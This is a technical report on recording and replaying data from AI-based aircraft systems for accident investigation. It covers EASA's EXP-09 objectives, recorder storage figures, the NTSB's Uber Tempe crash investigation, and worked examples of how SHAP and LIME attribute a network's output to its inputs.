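The reference to distribution in EXP-05 is important because a monitor that checks each feature separately would pass any combination of in-range values, even one unlike anything in the training data. For example, an airspeed of 120 knots and a maximum landing weight may both be within range, but an airliner should never land that slowly at that weight.

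An investigator could quickly see from these records whether the system had detected anything unusual. The absence of a warning would not prove that conditions were normal, because a monitor can miss a problem and a network can produce a wrong output with high confidence. In the helicopter case, the investigator would want the images to check whether the haze should have triggered a warning.

EXP-08 places the monitoring results among the data recorded for routine safety monitoring, under a provision that does not require crash protection. EASA's list for accident investigation does not mention these results by name. Applicants should also record them in crash-protected memory, because investigators can use them to answer one of their basic questions.

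### What EXP-09 requires an aircraft to record

EXP-09 requires a means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA describes three uses for these data. An airline can monitor how safely its crews use the system, the applicant can check whether conditions in service are drifting from those assumed in the design, and a state can investigate an accident. EASA allows one recorder to serve several purposes, and often prefers the AI system to send its data to a dedicated recorder instead of storing them itself.

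EASA's anticipated means of compliance describe how it expects an applicant to meet the objective. Recording should start automatically no later than the AI system does and continue for as long as the system operates (EXP-09-1). EXP-09-2 and EXP-09-3 cover routine monitoring, including access to enough data to find trends.

EXP-09-4 covers accident investigation. The data should be sufficient to "accurately reconstruct" the sequence of inputs and outputs. Investigators should also be able to use them to identify when cooperation between the system and its user deteriorated, and any unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident. EASA adds that this may require recording voice communications or images of the user's actions at a workstation.

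EXP-09-4 refers to the inputs and outputs of the whole AI-based system. In the helicopter case, the system's input is the camera image, but the network may receive a smaller image with corrected colours. The system's output is the traffic display, but the network may produce a list of possible objects, most of which later software discards. A recording of only the system's inputs and outputs could leave an investigator unable to tell whether the network missed the glider or another component removed it.

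EASA does not define "accurately". A video may be accurate enough for a person to reconstruct the flight but still differ from the numbers the network received. EXP-09-4 also does not set a minimum length for the recording or mention the network's weights or internal state. An applicant and EASA would have to settle these points for each project.

Under EXP-09-5, an airborne system needs crashworthy memory on board that keeps its data for long periods without electrical power. There must be means to find the memory and retrieve data from it, even if it is damaged. Investigators must also have the tools and documents to turn the data into a form that people can analyse. EXP-09-5 does not require the manufacturer to supply a copy of the network that investigators can run.

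The crashworthy memory would be new equipment for some aircraft. EASA gives the flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder as examples of such memory and notes that large aeroplanes and large helicopters must carry them. Daedalean has applied to install its detector in small helicopters, many of which carry neither recorder.

Recording what the crew saw is easier on the newest large aircraft. ICAO's Annex 6 requires large aeroplane types whose manufacturers applied for certification from 2023 onwards to record the information on cockpit displays and the crew's use of switches. Older types are exempt, so an AI system added to one would need its own record of every message shown.

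### What the later drafts may change

These provisions are still guidance, but EASA's rulemaking task builds on them, so they could shape binding rules. NPA 2025-07 includes acceptable means of compliance alongside the draft specifications, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Neither EASA's summary of the proposal nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists any changes to data recording.

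The extension of Issue 03 to Level 3 still matters for recording, because when a person supervises a drone from the ground, the wreckage cannot contain a full account of what that person saw and did. In December 2025 EUROCAE (2025) invited comments on a draft recording standard for advanced air mobility, which includes drones. The draft covers the aircraft, the control link and the control station. An investigator would need recordings from all three with synchronised clocks, because a command that arrives two seconds late can look like a slow decision by the supervisor or the neural network.

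General AI standards may be less useful for replay. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging, covers events that help people analyse hazardous situations, but its specific provisions on input data concern remote biometric identification. An event log could show when a detector raised a warning without preserving the images that led to it.

### How much an aircraft can store

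A colour camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels produces three bytes for each pixel. At 10 frames a second, the raw data come to

1920 × 1080 × 3 × 10 = 62,208,000 bytes a second

or about 62 megabytes a second and 5.6 terabytes in 25 hours. ICAO's standard for flight data recorders on large aeroplanes is to keep at least the last 25 hours. A recorder that takes 1,024 twelve-bit words a second, a common format, stores about 138 megabytes in that time. One camera produces 40,500 times as much data, and a traffic detector may need several cameras.

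Ordinary solid-state drives can hold several terabytes, but protecting that much memory in a crash is harder. EUROCAE's ED-112A, a widely used specification for crash-protected recorders, requires the memory to survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A manufacturer would have to make the larger memory meet that standard and record 62 megabytes a second throughout the flight.

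Functions with only a few numerical inputs do not have this problem. Ten features of four bytes each, recorded ten times a second, take 36 megabytes in 25 hours. Existing flight data may be too coarse for replay, because the recorder can round a value or sample it less often than the network reads it.

In the stopping-distance example from the first section, each knot of tailwind on a wet runway adds 20 metres to the prediction. Suppose the network received a tailwind of 4.2 knots and the recorder stored 4. A replay using the recorded value would predict a stopping distance 4 metres shorter. If the original prediction exceeded the remaining runway by 2 metres, the aircraft would have warned the crew, but the replay would produce no warning.

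Designers have several options for recording images. The figures below are for one camera, and the last row assumes the system records ten four-byte numbers for each of 20 objects, ten times a second.

| What the aircraft keeps | Memory needed | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video for 25 hours | 5.6 TB | Replay the whole system from the camera onwards |
| Raw video for the last 10 minutes | 37 GB | Do the same for the end of the flight |
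| The network's own input, at 640 by 360 pixels, for 25 hours | 622 GB | Replay the network, but not check how earlier software prepared the images |
| Compressed video at 8 megabits a second for 25 hours | 90 GB | See roughly what the camera saw and attempt an approximate replay |
| Detected objects, confidence and monitor results for 25 hours | 0.7 GB | Establish what the network put out, without replay |

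Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel value, might halve the larger figures. Video compression saves much more space by changing pixel values in ways that people hardly notice, but those changes can alter a network's output. A designer could compress the images before they reach the network, so that the network and the recorder receive the same data. The developers would then have to train and test the network on compressed images.

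Another way to save memory is to record images only when the network detects something. This would fail in the helicopter case, because a network that missed the glider would not trigger the recording. The aircraft needs to record continuously and overwrite the oldest data.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the network's exact input for the last 10 minutes, and compressed video and the network's outputs for 25 hours. With the figures above, that takes about 95 gigabytes per camera. Investigators could replay the final minutes from the exact input and use the rest to check whether the detector had missed other aircraft on earlier flights. Ten minutes would be too short for a function such as diversion planning, where the decisive recommendation may come an hour before the accident, but that function uses far less data, so its recorder could keep everything.

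### Keeping the recording after the event

A short recording is also easy to lose if the aircraft lands safely. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could not hear the crew during the event because the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of audio and had overwritten it. A ten-minute image memory would overwrite its evidence much sooner unless the system saved it automatically or the crew could easily stop the recording.

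Ireland's investigators recommended that EASA find and correct gaps in how operators handle, preserve and protect flight recordings. EASA replied in January 2026 that it already knew of the matter and had addressed it thoroughly while preparing a proposal in 2019 (AAIU, 2026). The recommendation did not concern AI, but a learned function would add to what an operator must preserve, including software versions that a maintenance team might replace after the event.

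Loss of electrical power is another risk. Both recorders on a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, EASA has acknowledged that some aircraft powered both recorders from the same electrical supply. EASA also found that strong vibration had sometimes caused sensors meant to stop recording after a crash to stop it early. It has proposed changes to cockpit voice recorders' power supplies and to the way recorders stop after a crash. FlightGlobal reported that EASA decided against requiring backup power for flight data recorders, partly because the change would be complex.

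The worst case for a learned function is that the network keeps running after its recorder stops. The investigator would then have no evidence of the outputs that mattered most. Designers could prevent this by giving the recorder a power supply at least as reliable as the network's.

### What exact replay requires

Replaying a locked network on the recorded data works only if the conditions match those in the aircraft. Besides the exact inputs, the investigator needs:

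- **The weights.** They do not change in flight, so the manufacturer can archive them and the aircraft need only record which version it carried. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, can confirm that the archived copy is identical.
- **The software version.** This includes the code that runs the network and the code that turns its results into a warning.
- **The preprocessing.** Software may crop, shrink or brighten each image before the network receives it. It may also use calibration values that are particular to one camera on one aircraft.
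- **The internal state.** A traffic detector may report an object only after the network has found it in three of the last five frames. Replay that starts with an empty memory can miss an alert that the aircraft gave.
- **The timing.** An overloaded processor may skip frames or receive data late, so the investigator needs to know which inputs the network actually used and in what order.
- **The hardware arithmetic.** Different processors can round the same calculation differently.

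Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms, because computers store most fractions and large numbers with limited precision. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves 100,000,000 because the format has no room for the extra digit, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. Neural networks add up thousands of products, and graphics processors may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

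The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they matter near a threshold. If the detector displays an object when confidence reaches 0.5, a change from 0.5001 to 0.4999 removes it from the display. The surest solution is to replay on the same type of processor with the same settings. A manufacturer could also design the onboard software to add numbers in a fixed order.

The network in the aircraft may also differ from the one its developers trained. Engineers often reduce the precision of the weights to make the network run faster on board. Cima and colleagues point out that the onboard platform usually differs from the development platform, and that developers must show that the transfer preserves the network's performance. Two versions that perform equally well can still produce different outputs from the same input, so an investigator should replay the onboard version.

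Recording the outputs as well as the inputs lets the investigator check the replay. If the replay reproduces the recorded outputs frame by frame, it is probably sound, and the investigator can use it as a starting point for runs that change one input. If it does not, something on the list is missing or wrong, and an explanation calculated from that replay may describe an output the network never produced in flight.

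Someone has to keep these materials for as long as the aircraft flies, which may be 30 years. The manufacturer may change owners in that time, as Daedalean already has. An authority could ask manufacturers to deposit the network, its software and a working test computer with an independent body. This would also reduce investigators' dependence on a company whose product may have contributed to the accident.

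### The Tempe investigation

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB (2019) used the car's detailed logs to reconstruct what the system had done.

The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms, and the system began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact.

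The logs recorded what the system output and when. To find out why the design allowed that output, the NTSB also examined how Uber had built the system. Uber's engineers had not designed it for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, so it could not classify Herzberg as a pedestrian where she was. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had looked down for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

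Uber later ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own correction, but the example shows why recorded inputs are valuable, because without them Uber could have tested the change only on a re-creation of the crash.

The NTSB reached its main findings without calculating how much each part of the sensor data contributed to each classification. The sequence of outputs, the written design and the video of the driver were enough to support several safety recommendations, but they did not show why the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. An investigator would need to know why if the main weakness were the changing labels rather than the rules applied to them.

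Aviation investigators may not have such good evidence. Uber was testing its system, so it had reason to log far more data than a finished product would. The car also survived the collision with its data intact, whereas an aircraft accident can destroy everything outside the protected memory.

### The "ethical black box"

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They argued that this record would be essential for discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and for establishing who was responsible.

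The technical part of the proposal fits aviation well, but assigning responsibility is outside the purpose of an Annex 13 investigation. Litigants might also want to use detailed recordings of how a crew used an AI system as evidence in court. Many states restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for this reason, and pilots will probably want similar protection for the new recordings.

The network's internal data need not take up much memory. If the network processes each input separately, the input and weights determine the value of every unit, so an investigator with an exact replay can calculate all the values later. SHAP and LIME attributions can also be calculated later. The aircraft needs to store an attribution only if it showed it to the crew, as evidence of what they saw.

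The images need to be stored along with the attributions, even though discarding them would save memory. Without the images in the helicopter case, the recording might show that a patch of sky had the largest influence on the output, but nobody could check whether the glider was in that patch or whether the attribution was correct.

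## How SHAP and LIME produce an explanation

A network f takes M features, x₁ to x_M, and returns a score f(x). An attribution method gives each feature xᵢ a number φᵢ, called its attribution, which is meant to show how much that feature contributed to that one score.

For some models, a person can work out the attributions by hand. Suppose a model adds 20 metres to the stopping distance for every knot of tailwind, whatever the other features are. A 9-knot tailwind then contributes 180 metres compared with calm air, or 140 metres compared with a typical tailwind of 2 knots. Even this simple calculation involves an implicit choice of baseline, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. A neural network has no fixed rate per knot, so its attributions can't be calculated this way.

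SHAP and LIME remove features from a network's input and record how the output changes. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), every method of this kind involves choosing how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to turn the results into one number per feature. SHAP and LIME differ mainly in how they remove features and how they summarise the results. Both give post hoc explanations, working from outside an already trained network and running it many times on altered inputs.

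### A network that advises a go-around

In a go-around, the crew abandon a landing and climb away. This invented network advises one when its risk score is 0.5 or more. It has three yes/no features: A is 1 if the aircraft is too fast, B is 1 if there is a tailwind, and C is 1 if the runway is wet. The score is

f = 0.1 + 0.6AB + 0.2C

The product AB is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Excess speed and a tailwind together add 0.6 to the score, but either one alone adds nothing.

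A very small neural network can compute this formula exactly. One unit computes max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and another passes C on unchanged. The last layer adds 0.6 times the first result, 0.2 times the second, and 0.1. Because the formula is known, we can compare each explanation with what the network does.

On the flight in question all three features were present, so the score was 0.9 and the network advised a go-around.

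### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. LIME relies on the idea that a simple model may imitate a complicated one well enough near a single input, even if the imitation would fail elsewhere.

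LIME has four steps:

1. It describes the input as a list of yes/no features that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image. In the original input every one of them is 1.
2. It makes altered copies, each with a random selection of these features switched to 0. It turns each copy z′ back into a full input z and runs the network to get f(z).
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
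4. It fits a simple model g to the network's outputs, so that errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is the family of simple models allowed, L measures how badly g imitates the network near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version g is linear, and the error is

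L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the altered copies. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the copies become less similar. A small σ therefore makes the explanation more local.

The penalty Ω rules out any model that uses more than K features, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Testing every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the weights of the chosen features by least squares.

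The go-around network has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. With equal weights, the best linear model is

g = −0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C

| A: too fast | B: tailwind | C: wet runway | Network's score | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
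| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Each coefficient here is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. The four inputs with excess speed (A) average 0.5 and the four without it average 0.2, so the coefficient of A is 0.3. B has the same coefficient by symmetry, and the coefficient of C is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2. The intercept of −0.05 makes the linear model's average equal the network's average of 0.35.

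For the actual flight, the linear model gives 0.75 instead of 0.9. It is off by 0.15 on every row, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent two features that matter only together. R-squared, a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the network's scores that the linear model reproduces. The squared errors sum to 0.18 and the total variation is 0.62, so R-squared is 1 − 0.18/0.62 = 0.71. The linear model still falls on the correct side of 0.5 on all eight rows.

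The limit K can also change which factors the reader sees. If the analyst set K to two, LIME would keep speed and tailwind and leave out the wet runway.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the network on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Without that measure, an investigator cannot tell from the LIME coefficients whether the linear model behaves like the network.

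### LIME with measurements instead of yes/no features

LIME's public software turns measurements such as airspeed and tailwind into yes/no features by sorting each one into bins. By default it uses four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. If a quarter of the recorded landings had tailwinds between 3 and 6 knots, and the accident flight had a tailwind of 5 knots, the feature becomes "tailwind between 3 and 6 knots".

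Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. To make an altered copy, the software picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value from it. Each yes/no feature is 1 if the copy's value is in the same bin as the original flight's. The coefficient for tailwind therefore compares 3 to 6 knots with all other tailwinds, weaker and stronger. If more tailwind always raises the network's score, the effects of the weaker and stronger tailwinds on this comparison can partly cancel out.

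Two landings whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies. A landing with a 3.5-knot tailwind could have the same attributions as one with 5.5 knots, even if the network gave them quite different scores. *Explainability Fact Sheets*, in its 2019 assessment of LIME, notes that sorting values into bins before sampling also spreads the copies over the whole range of the data, so only the weights make the explanation local.

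Binning also affects how people should read a LIME coefficient. Under LIME's default settings, a tailwind coefficient measures the effect of being inside the bin rather than outside it, so it would be wrong to read it as an effect per knot. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a LIME coefficient as the change in the outcome when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, which is how people read an ordinary linear model.

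### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley, who worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among partners when each one's contribution depends on who else takes part. SHAP treats the features as the partners and the network's output as the proceeds.

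SHAP starts from reference data, which supply a value for any feature it treats as absent. In the go-around example, the reference is all zeros, which means correct speed, no tailwind and a dry runway. The network's score for that input is 0.1. SHAP then switches the features to their real values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the score.

The credit each feature gets depends on the order. If speed comes first, it changes nothing, and the tailwind then gets the full 0.6. If the tailwind comes first, speed gets the 0.6. SHAP averages each feature's credit over every order instead of choosing one.

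| Order of switching | A: too fast | B: tailwind | C: wet runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The three averages add up to 0.8, which is the flight's score of 0.9 minus the reference score of 0.1.

The Shapley formula gives the same averages without listing each order:

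φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For excess speed (A), S can be the empty set, {B}, {C} or {B, C}. The fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding A changes the score by 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The attribution is therefore 0.6/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.3.

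### What it means for a feature to be absent

An ordinary network needs a value for every feature, so nobody can simply leave one out. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's average output over cases in which the features in S have their actual values. Since this average is hard to calculate, they also propose approximations. Chen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "absent", each with its own version of the Shapley value:

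- **Baseline.** The absent feature takes one fixed value, as in the all-zero reference.
- **Marginal.** The analyst fills in the absent features from many past cases in turn and averages the outputs, ignoring whether the values are compatible with the features still present.
- **Conditional.** The analyst does the same but uses only values that could plausibly occur with the features still present.

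Suppose a network uses landing weight and approach speed. A heavier aircraft has to fly faster, so the two are strongly related. A marginal calculation of weight's contribution may combine the accident aircraft's high weight with the approach speed of a nearly empty one. No crew would fly a heavy aircraft that slowly, and the network was probably not trained on inputs like this. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such unrealistic inputs can produce misleading attributions.

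A conditional calculation avoids these inputs but can give credit to a feature that the network does not use. Even if the network did not use weight, knowing the weight would narrow the range of likely speeds, which would change the average output. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index, but conditional attributions still ranked the index as important because it is related to measurements the model did use.

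An investigator usually wants to know how the network itself used its inputs, so the marginal version is the more natural choice. It is also much easier to compute. With either version, different reference data can give different attributions for the same flight, so the choice of reference data needs a justification.

### The properties that single out the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee consider every method that explains an output as a starting value φ₀ plus one number for each feature. They list three properties that such a method should have:

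- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the attributions add up exactly to the network's output.
- **Missingness.** A feature marked as missing from the original input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the network changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more in every combination, its attribution must not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that, given a rule for absent features, the Shapley value is the only attribution with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME lacks local accuracy in the go-around example, where its attributions add up to 0.75 instead of 0.9.

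This proof is a strong reason to prefer SHAP to a method with arbitrary weights, but it does not determine what "absent" should mean. Chen and colleagues note that the baseline, marginal and conditional versions all have these properties, each for its own definition of v(S). Two analysts can therefore apply the theorem correctly and still report different numbers for the same flight.

The properties also do not show that a single number per feature is a good description. The equal split between speed and tailwind follows from the symmetry of the formula, and most people seem to find it natural. For *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) asked 34 people to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough that raised the risk only when they occurred together. An equal split was the most common answer. This is evidence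 that people find the split plausible, but not that it describes what the model computed, because they were judging only how to share credit.

The split also hides the fact that speed and tailwind affect the go-around network's output only when they occur together. Two features that each added 0.3 independently would get the same attributions. Lundberg and colleagues address this with SHAP interaction values, which separate the effect of each feature alone from the effect of each pair. For this network, the values are 0 for speed alone, 0 for tailwind alone, 0.2 for the wet runway and 0.6 for the combination of speed and tailwind, which matches the formula. These explanations are longer, since a network with 20 features has 190 pairs.

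### Why exact SHAP values are expensive

Each feature can be present or absent, so M features have 2^M combinations, and the Shapley formula uses all of them. The times below assume the network takes one millisecond to run.

| Features | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

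These figures are for a single reference value per feature. A marginal calculation with 100 past landings would take 100 times as long. An investigation lasts months, so exact values are realistic for a function with 10 or 20 numerical inputs, but not for one with 40. For larger networks, analysts have to approximate the values.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP is the version closest to LIME. It switches features on and off, runs the network and fits a linear model, but it replaces LIME's closeness weights with

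π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many from M. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and no complexity penalty, the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values.

The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the linear model to be exact for the flight and for the reference. Among the other combinations, those with very few or very many features have the most weight. With 10 features, a combination containing one feature has 70 times the weight of a combination containing five.

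With three features, the six combinations in between all have a weight of 1/3. The result for the go-around network is

g = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.2C

LIME gave the same coefficients with a different intercept. Kernel SHAP's model matches the network's score exactly for the flight and the reference, but is off by 0.3 on four of the other six combinations. For an aircraft too fast on a wet runway with no tailwind, it gives 0.6, which would mean a go-around, while the network gives 0.3. SHAP values therefore divide one score among the inputs but do not reliably predict other scores.

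When there are too many combinations to run them all, Kernel SHAP runs the network on a random sample, so two runs can give slightly different attributions. The differences shrink as the sample grows. In tests on tree-based models with 10 and 79 features, Chen and colleagues found that a version pairing each combination with its opposite improved fastest. With 280 features, methods that devote more of the sample to the most variable features did better.

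### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP, which builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, is designed for neural networks and uses their weights. It runs the network on the flight and on the reference, and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. It then works backwards from the last layer, dividing each unit's difference among that unit's inputs.

For example, the unit from the stopping-distance network in the first section computes h = max(0, t + 10r − 5), and each increase of 1 in h adds 20 metres. With a tailwind of 4 knots (t = 4) and a wet runway (r = 1), the sum t + 10r − 5 is 9, so h is 9. With a reference of no tailwind and a dry runway, the sum is −5 and h is 0. The sum has risen by 14 and h by 9, so Deep SHAP multiplies each input's contribution to the sum by 9/14. This attributes 4 × 9/14 × 20 ≈ 51 metres to the tailwind and 10 × 9/14 × 20 ≈ 129 metres to the wet runway.

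The exact Shapley values are different. The tailwind alone leaves h at 0, and the wet runway alone raises it to 5. The tailwind adds 0 when included first and 4 when included second, which averages 2, or 40 metres. The wet runway adds 5 when included first and 9 when included second, which averages 7, or 140 metres.

| | Deep SHAP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 51 m | 40 m |
| Wet runway | 129 m | 140 m |
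| Total | 180 m | 180 m |

Both add up to 180 metres, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Deep SHAP treats the unit as if it responded at a constant rate, but the unit does not respond until the sum passes zero. In a network with many layers, the errors of many units combine.

Deep SHAP is fast because its work grows with the size of the network and the number of reference cases, instead of doubling with every added feature. It gives the same answer every time for the same reference data, but that answer is not necessarily exact. As of 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no method specific to neural networks that could estimate the conditional version.

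### Tree SHAP, and which versions suit a neural network

Tree SHAP explains decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions such as "is the tailwind above 5 knots?", and models that add up the results of many trees. It does not apply to neural networks. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to follow all the combinations of features down the branches at the same time. For M features and T trees with at most L end points and a depth of D, this cuts the computation time from the order of TL2^M to TLD². They explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

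One form of Tree SHAP computes exact marginal values faster than any general method can for neural networks. This makes tree models attractive for research on flight data. But if an aircraft carries a neural network and an analyst trains a tree model on the same data, Tree SHAP explains the tree model, and its output is not evidence of how the network made its decision.

| Version | Models | Use for a neural network | Main weakness |
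|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Any | Yes, with about 20 features or fewer | Work doubles with each added feature |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Yes | Random variation when it samples |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Yes, with access to the weights | Approximation errors that more computing does not remove |
| Tree SHAP | Decision trees | No | Explains only tree models |

Because these versions can give different results, naming only "SHAP" in an accident report would not let anyone check the result. Chen and colleagues recommend that analysts state how they treated absent features, which reference data they used and how they estimated the values. Analysts who used random samples should also discuss whether the estimates had stabilized. An investigator could test this by repeating the calculation with a larger sample.

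### Cutting an image into features

A 640 by 360 image contains 230,400 pixels. A single pixel means little to a person, and removing it would rarely change the model's output. LIME therefore divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and treats each patch as a feature that is either present or absent. Kernel SHAP can use the same patches. Deep SHAP can assign a number to every pixel, but an analyst would normally add these numbers up over larger areas to interpret them.

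*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default procedure for images. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels by colour and position, typically into about 100 patches. LIME then makes 1,000 altered images, in each of which every patch has a 50% chance of being replaced by its own average colour. It highlights the patches with the highest positive coefficients in the linear model it fits to the results, usually five patches.

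The closeness weights depend only on how many patches are off. With the default settings, an altered image has a weight of 0.98 when a tenth of its patches are off, 0.50 when half are off and 0.02 when nine tenths are off.

LIME can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its answers to 27 people, and 10 trusted the classifier. They then showed the same people LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible reason for its answers rose from 12 to 25.

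The white glider in haze from the previous section would be a harder case, because Quickshift groups pixels by colour and could put the glider in the same patch as the sky around it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's division into patches fails when an image is noisy or something partly covers an object, and its method lets people draw the patches by hand. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four algorithms for dividing an image into patches and found that the parts marked as relevant varied strongly between them. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the areas that a person had marked.

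Averaging the colour of a patch may also remove little information. A patch of pale glider against pale sky looks almost the same after averaging, so its coefficient could be close to zero even if the network depended on that patch.

LIME's number for a patch can also fall simply because the segmentation algorithm cut an object into smaller patches. Suppose a detector's score jumps from 0 to 1 only when all four patches that make up a glider are visible. SHAP gives each patch 0.25. If LIME weights its samples nearly equally, it gives each patch about 0.125, because its coefficients halve with every extra patch the detector needs, as Garreau and Mardaoui show.

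The helicopter investigator would want to know whether the network would have detected the glider without the haze. Neither SHAP nor LIME can show this by switching patches off, because haze affects the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since no patch can explain a label that depends on the tone of the whole picture.

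The investigator would also have to choose which output to explain. A missed glider has no entry in the network's list of detections, so the calculation would have to use an internal number, such as the network's confidence that there was an aircraft at the glider's position.

### Cutting a time series into features

Some learned functions use a history of measurements instead of a single set. Five measurements recorded ten times a second for thirty seconds produce 1,500 values. Removing one value from the middle of a steady record would have almost no effect, because the values around it contain nearly the same information. Analysts therefore cut the record into segments and treat each segment as one feature.

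The simplest way to divide the record is into segments of equal length. Six five-second segments for each of the five measurements give 30 features. But if the airspeed starts to fall after 12 seconds, one segment will contain both the end of the steady period and the beginning of the fall. Change-point methods try to cut the record where the pattern of the measurements changes.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared equal segments with several change-point methods. One of these methods, ClaSP, found only one segment with its default settings, so the researchers had to change the settings. A single segment would make the explanation useless, because SHAP would assign it the whole difference between the output and the reference.

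*ShapeX* (2025) learns short characteristic patterns from the data, finds the parts of a new record that match them, and calculates a Shapley value for each part. In flight data, such a pattern might be the rise of the nose just before touchdown. This could make explanations easier to understand, but it also adds another learned model whose mistakes an investigator would have to consider.

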